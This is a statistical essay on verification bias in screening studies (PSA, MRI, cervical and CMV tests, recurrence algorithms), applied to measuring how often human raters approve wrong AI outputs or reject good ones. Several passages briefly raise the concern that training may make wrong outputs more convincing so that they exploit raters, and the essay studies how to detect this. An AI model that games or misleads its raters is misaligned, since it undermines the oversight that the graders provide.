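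In *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men* (2004), Thompson and colleagues studied 2,950 men in the placebo group whose results had been normal throughout. The final biopsy found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The share rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% of men at 0.5 ng/ml or below to 26.9% of those between 3.1 and 4.0 ng/ml, so no PSA cutoff ruled out cancer.

A second paper, *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005), covers all 5,587 men in the placebo group who had a biopsy at any point, 1,225 of whom had cancer. A reader's response to BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005) breaks these men down by PSA:

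| PSA (ng/mL) | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.0 | 581 | 3,162 | 15.5% |
| 2.1 to 4.0 | 393 | 930 | 29.7% |
| Above 4.0 | 251 | 270 | 48.2% |
| Total | 1,225 | 4,362 | 21.9% |

If biopsies had been limited to the 521 men with a PSA above 4.0, the trial would have found 251 cancers and missed 974, and a complete-case analysis would have put sensitivity at 100%. The measured sensitivity at that cut-off was 251/1,225 (20.5%), with a false-positive rate of 270/4,362 (6.2%). Lowering the cut-off to 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4% and the false-positive rate to 61.1%. The AUC was 0.678.

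### How well the model did

The corrected AUC was 0.86, well above the 0.678 measured in the trial. The corrected sensitivity for men under 60 was 18%, close to the measured 20.5%, but most of the trial's men were older than that by the time of their biopsy. (The 2,950 men with normal results were between 62 and 91.) For men of 60 and over, the model's sensitivity was 35%, well above what the trial measured.

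Even that comparison is inexact, because the trial only admitted men with a PSA of 3.0 or less. This excluded men whose cancer had already raised their PSA above that level, and the test finds those cancers most easily. The limit would therefore lower both the measured sensitivity and the AUC compared with a screening programme open to everyone. Differences in the biopsies probably matter less. Doctors in St Louis usually took five to eight cores, and those in the trial took at least six, according to NEJM Clinician. Any biopsy of this kind can miss a small tumour, so neither study had a perfect reference test.

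The trial also had partial verification. About 35% of the men in the 2005 analysis never had a biopsy, and those who did were more likely to have a high PSA, an abnormal examination or a family history of the disease. Bradley and colleagues report that adjusting for this lowered the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.678. A correction changes the estimate much less when two-thirds of the men have already been checked.

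A test's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a miss. Another response on the BMJ page argues that at least half of the cancers in men's prostates would never cause illness, so overlooking them is not an important failure. When only the most aggressive tumours count as disease, the AUC in the 2005 paper rises from 0.678 to 0.827. Raters' error rates depend on the reference grade in the same way, because experts who accept outputs with trivial flaws will find more good work among the rejections than experts who don't.

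At least part of the gap in AUC may have a simpler explanation than these differences. Cronin and Vickers, in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), noticed that Punglia's corrected sensitivity for men under 60 stayed at 100% for every cut-off below 0.9. This implies that the biopsies found no cancer in men below that level, roughly half of the 4,556 men under 60. They estimate that finding a single cancer in that group would have cut the corrected sensitivity at 0.9 from 100% to 80%, and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. Based on the Prevention Trial's results, they would expect well over 100 of those men to have cancer.

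### What happens when the checks find few missed cases

Cronin and Vickers give a small example to show why one patient can matter so much. Of 500 people screened, 100 have an abnormal scan, and biopsies find disease in 50 of the 75 who agree to one. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many of those 40 turn out to be ill:

| Diseased among the 40 checked negatives | Corrected sensitivity |
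|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each checked negative represents ten people, so each extra case among them adds ten missed patients, compared with only about 67 detected ones. The steps get larger towards the bottom of the table, where there are fewer missed patients.

Their simulation tests the same problem on a continuous score. It has 5,000 people, 10% of whom are ill, and a test with a true AUC of 0.750. The chance of being checked depends only on the test result and rises with it, so the data are missing at random, which is the correction's main assumption. When 10% of people are checked overall, that chance ranges from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% in the highest.

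Cronin and Vickers first drew the checked group five times from one simulated population. The lower half of test results included 99 ill people, but the checks found between zero and four of them. The corrected AUCs were 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. A reader of the medical literature would consider a test with an AUC of 0.550 useless and one with 0.852 good.

These swings depend on where the missed cases fall as well as how many there are. The runs with AUCs of 0.690 and 0.550 both had two missed cases, and the run with 0.852 had four. Only about three of the 500 people in the lowest tenth get checked, so one ill person among those three counts as about 167. In the fifth tenth, about 20 get checked, so one ill person counts as 25.

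They then repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times for each of several checking patterns:

| People checked | Chance of a check, lowest to highest tenth | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% throughout | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | 16% to 95% | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 3% to 74% | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% to 34% | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
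| 10%, spread more evenly | 6% to 14% | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost all at high results | 0% to 100% | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows are the most useful for designing a study. About 500 checks spread fairly evenly gave better estimates than about 3,000 checks that almost entirely avoided the lowest four tenths. With the steep 10% pattern, a study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

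The confidence intervals were also too narrow. They came from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate varies. If the observed data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't either, and the sensitivity will be 100% every time. Cronin and Vickers found a published example of such data in a 2004 study of a self-administered swab test for cervical disease. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% without an interval, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

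### What can be said for the corrections

The corrected AUCs in the simulation varied widely but were not badly biased. With the steep 10% pattern, they averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750. Using the uncorrected figures would be worse. In the 500-person example, the uncorrected sensitivity is 91%. The exact 95% interval for 5 cases in 40 is 4% to 27%, which puts the corrected sensitivity between about 38% and 80%, so 91% is too high even though the range is wide.

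Corrections can also work well when only a tiny share of negatives is checked, provided the checks find enough missed cases. Cronin and Vickers cite a 2002 heart-scan study in which only 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative scans (less than 2%) had an angiogram. Of those 97, 32 had disease, and the corrected sensitivity was 65%. It would have been 68% if 25 had had disease, and 62% if 40 had.

The remedy is to use an interval that allows for small counts and, where possible, to check more negatives at random. Cronin and Vickers mention random checks as a possible solution but make no specific recommendation. They write that whether such checks are appropriate depends on the disease, since a biopsy can harm a healthy person. Re-grading a rejected output carries no such risk and takes only an expert's time.

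More elaborate methods offer only limited help. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reports that multiple imputation has proved more robust than correction formulas in small samples, but Cronin and Vickers doubt that any method can overcome a count of zero. Comparisons of methods can easily leave that case out. Arifin and Yusof, for example, tested their resampling methods with 40% of negatives checked and discarded any simulated data set with an empty cell.

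### Re-grading 30 rejections

Suppose raters grade 1,000 outputs on a very hard task, approving 200 and rejecting 800. Experts re-grade all the approved outputs and find 150 correct and 50 wrong. They also re-grade a random 30 of the rejected outputs and find that all 30 are wrong, so the corrected false-negative rate is 0%.

An exact interval shows how little that zero establishes. Let *b* be the share of rejections that are good. The chance that 30 random rejections are all wrong is (1 − *b*)³⁰, and the upper end of a 95% interval is the value of *b* that makes this chance 2.5%:

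*b* = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) = 11.6%.

If 11.6% of the 800 rejections were good, that would be about 93 outputs, and the false-negative rate would be 93/(150 + 93), or 38%. The raters may reject no good work at all, or more than a third of it. Here are the same calculations for slightly different results:

| Good outputs among the 30 | False-negative rate (exact 95% interval) | False-positive rate (exact 95% interval) |
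|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (0–38%) | 5.9% (5.9–6.6%) |
| 1 | 15% (0.4–48%) | 6.1% (5.9–7.0%) |
| 2 | 26% (4–54%) | 6.3% (5.9–7.4%) |
| 3 | 35% (10–59%) | 6.5% (6.0–7.8%) |

These intervals cover only the uncertainty about the rejected outputs and treat the counts of approved outputs as fixed. If 20 rejected outputs were re-graded instead of 30 and none were good, the false-negative rate could be as high as 47%.

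A Bayesian analysis would replace the zero with a more plausible value, but the answer would depend largely on the prior. Arifin and Yusof explain that a prior can come from expert opinion or earlier research. Without either, researchers might choose a standard prior meant to express ignorance. One common choice treats every value of *b* as equally likely and gives an average *b* of 1/32, and so a false-negative rate of about 14%. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives an average of 0.5/31 and a rate of about 8%. Researchers can't tell from the 30 re-grades which prior is better.

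This problem is worse when rejections far outnumber good approvals, as normal PSA results far outnumber detected cancers. In the earlier example, with 340 rejections and 540 good approvals, finding no good outputs among 30 re-graded rejections would cap the false-negative rate at about 7%, which is quite informative.

The false-positive rate barely changes in the table, because nearly all the rejected outputs are wrong whether the experts find zero or three good ones. This helps anyone measuring exploitation of raters, but researchers also need the false-negative rate to tell whether training has made wrong outputs more convincing or whether raters have become more lenient toward all outputs, including good ones.

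A small sample of re-graded rejections can easily make it look as if training changed the false-negative rate when it didn't. Suppose experts re-grade 30 rejections from before training and find none good, then re-grade 30 from after training and find two. If the other counts stay the same, the corrected false-negative rate rises from 0% to 26%. But if training changed nothing and two of the 60 re-graded outputs are good, both will land in the same batch of 30 about half the time.

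## Cervical and prostate screening: comparing two tests when only positives are confirmed

The corrections so far all need some checked negatives. A comparison of two tests doesn't need them if the same people take both tests. Schatzkin and colleagues showed this in 1987, in *Comparing New and Old Screening Tests*. Their example was cervical cancer screening. The old test was the Pap smear, in which a technician examines cells under a microscope, and the new one was automated cytometry, in which a machine measures the cells. Doctors can't justify a biopsy for every woman with two normal results, so they never learn how many cancers both tests missed.

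### Why the unknown number cancels

Suppose *N* women in the study have the disease, of whom cytometry detects *a* and the Pap smear detects *b*. The two sensitivities are *a*/*N* and *b*/*N*. If every woman with a positive result on either test has a biopsy, doctors know *a* and *b* but not *N*. The ratio of the sensitivities is

(*a*/*N*) / (*b*/*N*) = *a*/*b*,

which no longer contains *N*. False positives work the same way. If *M* women are healthy, and the tests wrongly flag *c* and *d* of them, the ratio of the false-positive rates is (*c*/*M*) / (*d*/*M*) = *c*/*d*.

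Pepe and Alonzo extended the method in 2001 with regression models for the two ratios, which let researchers examine whether one test's advantage varies with factors such as a patient's age.

### Two groups of raters

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the raters (group A) approved 540 good outputs and 120 wrong ones. A second, slower group B now grades the same outputs and approves 510 good ones and 60 wrong ones. Suppose both groups approve 480 of the same good outputs and 40 of the same wrong ones. Experts then re-grade the 710 outputs that at least one group approved, 570 good and 140 wrong, but not the 290 that both groups rejected.

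| Good outputs among the 290 | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | A's sensitivity | B's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9% | 14.0% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| 30 (the truth) | 30.0% | 15.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 145 | 42.1% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| 290 | 85.7% | 42.9% | 62.8% | 59.3% |

In every row, group A's false-positive rate is exactly twice group B's, and its sensitivity is 1.06 times as high. Researchers could therefore measure how much hurry increases wrong approvals without re-grading any output that both groups rejected.

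Adding group B also lowers the upper limit on group A's false-positive rate from 100% to 86%, because group B approved 20 wrong outputs that group A had rejected.

The cancellation works for approvals but not for rejections. Group A's false-negative rate is half of group B's if none of the 290 are good, but 91% if they all are. The ratio of specificities has the same problem. *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (Samuelson and Abbey, 2016) shows that a rough guess at prevalence is often good enough to estimate that ratio, particularly when the disease is rare or the tests perform similarly. Neither condition holds here, because most outputs are good and the ratio of specificities runs from 0.84 in the first row to 0.25 in the last.

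The ratio of two is exact for these 1,000 outputs, but another batch would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√[ *d* / (*n*ᴀ × *n*ʙ) ],

where *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ are the numbers of wrong outputs that each group approved and *d* is the number that only one group approved. Here *d* is 80 + 20 = 100, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.5. The same formula applied to good outputs gives an interval of 1.02 to 1.10 for the ratio of sensitivities. The more the groups agree, the smaller *d* is and the narrower the interval, so a paired comparison can be quite precise.

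### Three screening tests for prostate cancer

The PROSTAGRAM study applied this design to three tests at once. It recruited 408 men aged 50 to 69 in Britain (Eldred-Evans, Burak and colleagues, 2021, *Population-Based Prostate Cancer Screening With Magnetic Resonance Imaging or Ultrasonography*). Each man was due to have a PSA test, a short magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and an ultrasound scan, and the people reading the scans did not know the PSA result. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any test was positive, meaning a PSA of at least 3 ng/mL or a score of at least 3 out of 5 on either scan. The men were told that a test was positive but not which one, so their decision about having a biopsy could hardly depend on which test it was.

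The biopsies found 17 clinically significant cancers. The table below treats clinically insignificant cancers as false positives and leaves out men who withdrew before a biopsy. Its last two columns divide each test's counts by those for PSA.

| Test | Significant cancers | False positives | Relative sensitivity | Relative false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA of 3 or more | 7 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
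| MRI score of 3 or more | 14 | 51 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| MRI score of 4 or more | 11 | 27 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Ultrasound score of 3 or more | 9 | 76 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Ultrasound score of 4 or more | 4 | 42 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

With a cut-off of 4, MRI found more cancers than PSA with slightly fewer false positives, while ultrasound did worse on both counts. Eldred-Evans and colleagues warn that the study was too small to compare detection rates. At the cut-off of 3, MRI found eight cancers that PSA missed, and PSA found one that MRI missed. With these counts, the formula above gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.6 for the relative sensitivity of 2.0.

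In a later paper on the same study, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022), Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues tried to estimate the absolute rates as well. They extended the Begg–Greenes correction to three tests by estimating the share of men with cancer separately for each of the eight combinations of results. They also tried multiple imputation, once with ordinary logistic regression and once with a penalised version designed for small numbers of cases. They used the 403 men with complete results, 166 of whom had a biopsy. They counted more MRI scans as positive than the main report did (about 97 instead of 72), so their ratios differ from those above.

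| Method | MRI false-positive rate | PSA false-positive rate | Ratio | MRI sensitivity | PSA sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 49.3% | 19.3% | 2.6 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 2.3 |
| Begg–Greenes | 21.1% | 8.4% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| Imputation | 21.2% | 8.5% | 2.5 | 82.2% | 35.6% | 2.3 |
| Penalised imputation | 21.4% | 8.5% | 2.5 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 2.3 |

The corrections cut both false-positive rates by more than half but barely change their ratio. Even the complete-case ratio is about right, because both rates have the same wrong denominator. The small differences between rows come mainly from 17 men who had a positive result but no biopsy.

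The corrected sensitivities depend heavily on one biopsy, although they look just as stable. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had flagged something on his MRI scan. He did not have significant cancer, so the Begg–Greenes correction assumes that none of the other 220 did either. If he had, the correction would have counted all 221 men as having significant cancer, and MRI's estimated sensitivity would have fallen from 88% to about 7%. The ratio of the sensitivities would still have been 2.4.

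Day and colleagues take the similar results from their methods as support for each method. But imputation also has to estimate the missing disease status of men whose tests were all negative, and it does so mostly by extrapolating from men who had at least one positive result. Day and colleagues themselves recommend verifying a random selection of men whose tests are all negative.

### When one test is higher on both rates

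Group A approves 30 more good outputs than group B but also 60 more wrong ones, so the ratios alone can't show which group is better. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, propose dividing the extra false positives by the extra true positives, which here gives two extra wrong approvals for each extra good one. In PROSTAGRAM, MRI with a cut-off of 3 produced 22 more false positives than PSA and found seven more cancers, or about three extra false positives per extra cancer.

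That is worthwhile, and group A is preferable for these outputs, if a wrong approval does less than half as much harm as a good approval does good. Otherwise, group B is preferable. We can calculate this, too, without knowing how many of the 290 outputs are good. Samuelson and Abbey show that tests can also be compared on a measure of expected utility, which weighs the benefits of detection against the harms of false alarms, without following up the negatives.

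Chock and colleagues point out that the trade-off depends on prevalence, so it applies only to the population studied. On the harder task described earlier, with 600 wrong outputs and 400 good ones, Group A would approve 90 more wrong outputs and 20 more good ones than the other group. That is 4.5 extra wrong approvals for each extra good one, although neither group's error rates had changed.

If only this trade-off is needed, experts can re-grade just the 190 outputs on which the groups disagreed, instead of all 710. Outputs that both groups approved add equally to both sides of the subtraction, so they cancel out. Calculating the ratios of the error rates requires re-grading all 710.

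### When some approvals go unchecked

*Consented Universal Newborn Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection* (Santander, Reuvers and colleagues, 2026) reports an Ontario study in which doctors did not verify all the positives. The study compared dried blood with dried saliva for detecting the virus, which can cause hearing loss. Both samples gave usable results for 39,047 babies. The reference was a urine test, which had to be done within 21 days of birth because a baby who tests positive later may have caught the virus after birth.

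Only 39 of the babies with positive results had the urine test in time, and 24 of them were infected. The saliva test had detected all 24 and the blood test 22, for a relative sensitivity of 1.09 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.23). The saliva test gave 14 false positives and the blood test gave two, for a relative false-positive rate of 7.0. When Santander and colleagues included later urine tests, the relative sensitivity rose to 1.28 and the relative false-positive rate to 8.0.

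Part of that rise may be due to verification bias. About 40% of the babies who were positive on both samples had a urine test in time, but only 20% of those positive on saliva alone did, so the main analysis tended to leave out infections that only saliva could find. If the babies tested in time were typical of others with the same pair of results, scaling up each group would give a relative sensitivity of about 1.18. That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on two infections among 15 babies positive on saliva alone and on a single baby positive on blood alone. The study had planned for 140 infected babies in order to detect a 10% advantage.

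The equivalent mistake with raters would be to re-grade most outputs that both groups approved but fewer of those that only the hurried group approved. If many of the hurried group's extra approvals were wrong, the study would understate the difference between the groups.

The same gap can appear when researchers add a test after verification has ended. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a 'stage-gated' approach for reporting prostate screening MRI* (Thorley, Parry and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists re-read the PROSTAGRAM scans with a stricter method. It recommended biopsies for 17 men, but two of them had been negative on every original test and had never had a biopsy. Eight of the other 15 had significant cancer, so the method's positive predictive value was 53% among men with biopsies, but could be from 47% to 59% among all 17. The same problem would arise if new raters graded old outputs,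 and experts would have to re-grade any that only the new raters had approved.

The radiologists also differed greatly in how many scans they called positive, from 14 to 72 each in the first stage of reading. A ratio measured with one set of raters may therefore not apply to another set given the same instructions.

Errors in the reference grade don't cancel either, because experts are probably most likely to approve the wrong outputs that both groups approved. If experts mistook 20 of those 40 outputs for good work, they would count 100 wrong approvals for group A and 40 for group B, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 2.

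### When the groups judge different outputs

Having both groups grade everything is expensive, so researchers may prefer to divide the outputs between them. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that the ratios still work with two separate groups of patients if the disease is equally common in both. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but people can drop out afterwards. In IMPROVE, a Dutch-led trial of two ways to collect samples for cervical screening, more women withdrew when a health worker was to take the sample than when they could take it themselves. Women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk, so the disease may not have been equally common in the two groups that remained.

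Their solution uses a design in which each person has one test first, and only those who test positive get the other test and the reference test. Among people with the disease, the relative sensitivity is

P(A positive | B positive) / P(B positive | A positive).

Both probabilities have the same numerator, the chance of being positive on both tests, which cancels when one is divided by the other. In the raters' example, group A approves 40 of the 60 wrong outputs that group B approved, and group B approves 40 of the 120 that group A approved. Dividing 40/60 by 40/120 gives 2, the correct ratio of false-positive rates. Each group would grade its own half of the outputs plus whatever the other group had approved, so an output rejected by the first group to grade it would not be graded again. The method assumes that the order of grading makes no difference, so the second group mustn't know that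 the first has already approved an output.

All these ratios compare raters, not models: two models produce different outputs, with different and unknown numbers of wrong ones, so nothing cancels.

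## Cancer recurrence records: checking all positives and a random sample of negatives

To compare one model before and after training, researchers have to re-grade some rejected outputs. Tang and colleagues study an algorithm that searches health records for recurrent breast cancer, where the equivalent of a rejected output is a patient the algorithm marks as negative. They work out how to choose which of these patients to check, how many to check, and how uncertain the results are.

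Recurrence is hard to find in the records because no single field shows it. The algorithm, RECUR, estimates the probability of recurrence from seven kinds of entry, such as chemotherapy, mastectomy and hospice care, and flags patients whose probability is above 34.1%. In the proposed design, reviewers read the charts of all the flagged patients and a simple random sample of the others.

### Scaling the sample up

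Suppose *a* flagged patients had a recurrence and *b* did not. Of the *N* patients the algorithm didn't flag, reviewers read *m* charts at random and find *c* recurrences. Each of these charts stands for *N*/*m* patients, so the estimated number of missed recurrences is *F* = *c* × *N*/*m*, and

sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *F*)

specificity = (*N* − *F*) / (*N* − *F* + *b*).

This is the inverse probability weighting used for the thallium scan, except that here the random draw guarantees that the diagnoses are missing at random.

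All the uncertainty comes from *F*. With *p* = *c*/*m*, its standard error is

SE(*F*) = *N* × √[ (1 − *m*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* − 1) ].

The factor 1 − *m*/*N* is the finite-population correction. It is zero when reviewers have read every chart, because nothing is then left to estimate about this group of patients. The standard error of sensitivity is SE(*F*) times *a*/(*a* + *F*)², and the standard error of specificity is SE(*F*) times *b*/(*N* − *F* + *b*)².

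### A test on charts that reviewers had already read

Tang and colleagues first simulated 162 scenarios with 3,000 patients each. Pooling the reviewed charts without weights overestimated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and underestimated specificity by 0.381. With weights, the average error was about 0.005 for sensitivity and almost zero for specificity, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

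The second test used real patients at Duke University, where reviewers had read all 3,336 charts. Of these patients, 2,503 had enough follow-up to show whether the cancer had returned within three years, and it had returned in 108. The published rates imply that RECUR flagged 136 patients, 68 of them correctly, and missed 40 recurrences among the other 2,367. Tang and colleagues then simulated having only some of the reviews by drawing 500 random samples of unflagged patients. They repeated this for recurrence within four and five years.

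| Recurrence within | Patients | Unflagged charts sampled | True sensitivity | Mean estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45–87% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49–94% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56–85% |

The estimates are about right on average, but any single one could be far off. At three years, a sample of 125 charts contains on average only two of the 40 missed recurrences, and each counts as 19 in the estimate. Estimated sensitivity is 78% if the sample contains one missed recurrence, 64% if it contains two, and 54% if it contains three. Specificity estimates were again much steadier, ranging from 97.1% to 97.2%, with a true value of 97.2%. Pooling the charts without weights would typically have given a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 64%.

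About one in nine samples would contain no missed recurrences, and the formula would then give a sensitivity of 100%. The published range for three years stops at 87%, so the analysis seems to have treated such samples differently.

The standard error is zero in that case, so Tang and colleagues use an exact limit, like the earlier one for 30 re-graded rejections but adjusted for the size of the group. If there are *K* missed cases, the chance that a random sample overlooks them all is

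(*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …, with *K* factors in all,

and the upper limit is the largest *K* for which this chance is at least 2.5%. For 125 charts out of 2,367, that is about 67 missed recurrences, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

### Choosing the sample size

The planning rule starts with a guess at the four outcomes. Investigators add up RECUR's predicted probabilities over the unflagged patients to get the expected number of missed recurrences, and over the flagged patients to get the expected number of correct flags. They put these numbers into the formulas above for several values of *m*, calculate the width of each interval, and take the smallest *m* that meets their targets. If none does, they can still see how much precision each extra batch of reviews would add.

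The guess matters only for planning, because the final estimates use the reviewed charts and the known sampling probabilities. Random sampling matters much more. In another simulation, patients with a recurrence had 1.2 times the odds of being picked in the second of two rounds of sampling. That was enough to bias sensitivity downwards and make its intervals less reliable.

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the interval seems decisive can also make an ordinary 95% interval unreliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated repeated looks at results from human checks of AI agents' work. When they recalculated the ordinary interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks, it contained the true value at every look in only 54% of runs. A wider interval designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%.

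### Sampling the riskier negatives more heavily

A simple random sample includes many patients who almost certainly had no recurrence. Tang and colleagues therefore offer a version with two phases. Reviewers first read a random pilot sample. The unflagged patients are already in five equal groups by predicted risk, and the pilot gives an estimate of the share of missed recurrences in each group. The remaining reviews then go to the groups in proportion to

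group size × √[ share × (1 − share) ].

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It assigns few reviews to a group in which almost everyone is healthy, since a small sample is enough to establish that. The procedure uses Neyman allocation only if the pilot suggests it would reduce the variance by more than about 9%. Otherwise, the procedure continues with a simple random sample.

The two-phase version reduced typical errors by only about 4%, even in simulations where predicted risk was a strong guide to the missed cases. It also made little difference on the Duke charts with a pilot of 75. The typical error in sensitivity was 13.7 percentage points with the two-phase version and 13.6 without it at three years, 10.8 and 11.1 at four years, and 8.2 and 8.0 at five.

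One reason is that RECUR's predictions didn't separate the missed cases well enough. Even if the share of missed recurrences in every group had been known exactly, Neyman allocation would have reduced the standard error by only 4% at three years and 10% at five. The other is that the pilot was too small to estimate those shares. At three years, 75 charts contain 1.3 missed recurrences on average, spread over five groups of about 15. To avoid estimates of zero, the procedure adds half a case to each group, so a group with one missed recurrence has an estimated share of 9% and a group with none has 3%. The first group then gets 1.7 times as many of the remaining reviews as the second, largely by luck.

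Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found something similar when estimating how often language models answer correctly. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error was 2.46 points when each group's share of the checks matched its size, and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the error to 4.56 points because the largest groups got too few. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sampling in proportion to group size gives nearly all the benefit of Neyman allocation without a pilot.

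### Re-grading 100 of the 340 rejections

In the 1,000-output example, raters approved 540 good outputs and 120 wrong ones, and the 340 rejections included 60 good outputs. Suppose experts re-grade all the approvals and a random 100 rejections. If the sample matches the true proportions, the estimated number of good rejections has a standard error of about 10.9. This gives

standard error of the false-negative rate = 10.9 × 540/600² = 1.6 percentage points

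standard error of the false-positive rate = 10.9 × 120/400² = 0.8 percentage points.

These figures describe only this batch of 1,000 outputs. The Begg–Greenes standard errors, which describe how raters would handle the model's outputs in general, are larger because another 1,000 outputs would include different mistakes.

| Rejections re-graded | False-positive rate, this batch | False-negative rate, this batch | False-positive rate, future outputs | False-negative rate, future outputs |
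|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 340 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

(Standard errors in percentage points.)

With 100 re-graded rejections from before training and 100 from after, the change in the false-positive rate would have a margin of error of about 6.7 points. Re-grading all the rejections would reduce that only to 6.4, because the margin depends mainly on the number of outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33%, researchers would need roughly 10,000 outputs from each version of the model.

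The planning rule also works here, but raters don't supply probabilities, so researchers have to use a pilot or an earlier study to guess what share of rejected outputs are good. Experts would need to re-grade about 110 rejections to estimate the false-negative rate for this batch to within 3 percentage points either way. A poor guess does little harm, since the researchers would have planned for about 90 rejections if they had guessed 10% and about 117 if they had guessed 30%.

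If none of the 100 re-graded rejections were good, the zero-case bound would allow at most 10 good outputs among all 340. The false-negative rate would then be at most 1.8%, and the false-positive rate between 26.1% and 26.7%.

Grouping the rejections could help more here than it did at Duke if raters noted which decisions were close. Suppose 45 of 100 borderline rejections were good outputs, as were 15 of 240 clear rejections. Neyman allocation would assign about 46 of the 100 re-grades to the borderline group and reduce the standard error of the batch's false-negative rate from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Sampling in proportion to group size would reduce it to 1.5.

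### Sampling from all the outputs

Experts could instead re-grade a random sample of all outputs, regardless of the raters' verdicts. Every output has the same chance of a re-grade, so even the complete-case error rates are right on average. Researchers can improve these estimates slightly by also using the known totals of 660 approvals and 340 rejections, as in the table below.

| What experts re-grade | Total | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
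|---|---|---|---|
| Every approval and 100 rejections | 760 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Random sample of all outputs | 760 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 150 approvals and 50 rejections | 200 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Random sample of all outputs | 200 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

(Standard errors for future outputs, in percentage points.)

For the same 760 re-grades, the random sample estimates the false-negative rate much better and the false-positive rate almost as well. Re-grading every approval makes sense when approvals are rare, as RECUR's flags were, or when researchers want to collect every wrong approval. Here it would find all 120, while the random sample would find about 91. If the aim is only to measure the error rates, many of those re-grades would be better used on rejections or new outputs.

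### Using a judge model to save expert time

A judge model is a language model that grades other models' outputs. It can grade all of them cheaply but makes mistakes, so researchers also have experts label a random sample and use those labels to correct for the mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of making this correction.

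The simplest version of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled sample from its overall result. Suppose a judge grades the 340 rejections and calls 80 of them good. In a random 100 that experts also label, the judge calls 24 good and the experts 18, so the judge is 6 points too generous. The corrected number of good rejections is

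80 − 340 × 0.06 = 59.6,

which gives a false-negative rate of 9.9%. This is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds noise. Suppose that this one accepts 45 of the 60 good rejections and 35 of the 280 wrong ones. The correction is then barely more precise than ignoring the judge and using the experts' labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

experts' share in the sample + λ × (judge's overall share − judge's share in the sample).

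Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives the simple version. Researchers estimate the best value from the labelled sample. For this judge it is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error of the batch's false-negative rate from 1.6 to 1.4 points. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 129 re-grades instead of 100.

The older Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead:

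share of good outputs = (judge's approval share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge is little better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and magnifies every error. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this correction is less precise than the simple form of prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, keeping 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the simple method and 27 to 30 with PPI++. However, the 41 to 49 votes used as labels would have given an interval of at most about 26 points on their own, so these rather weak judges do not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed.

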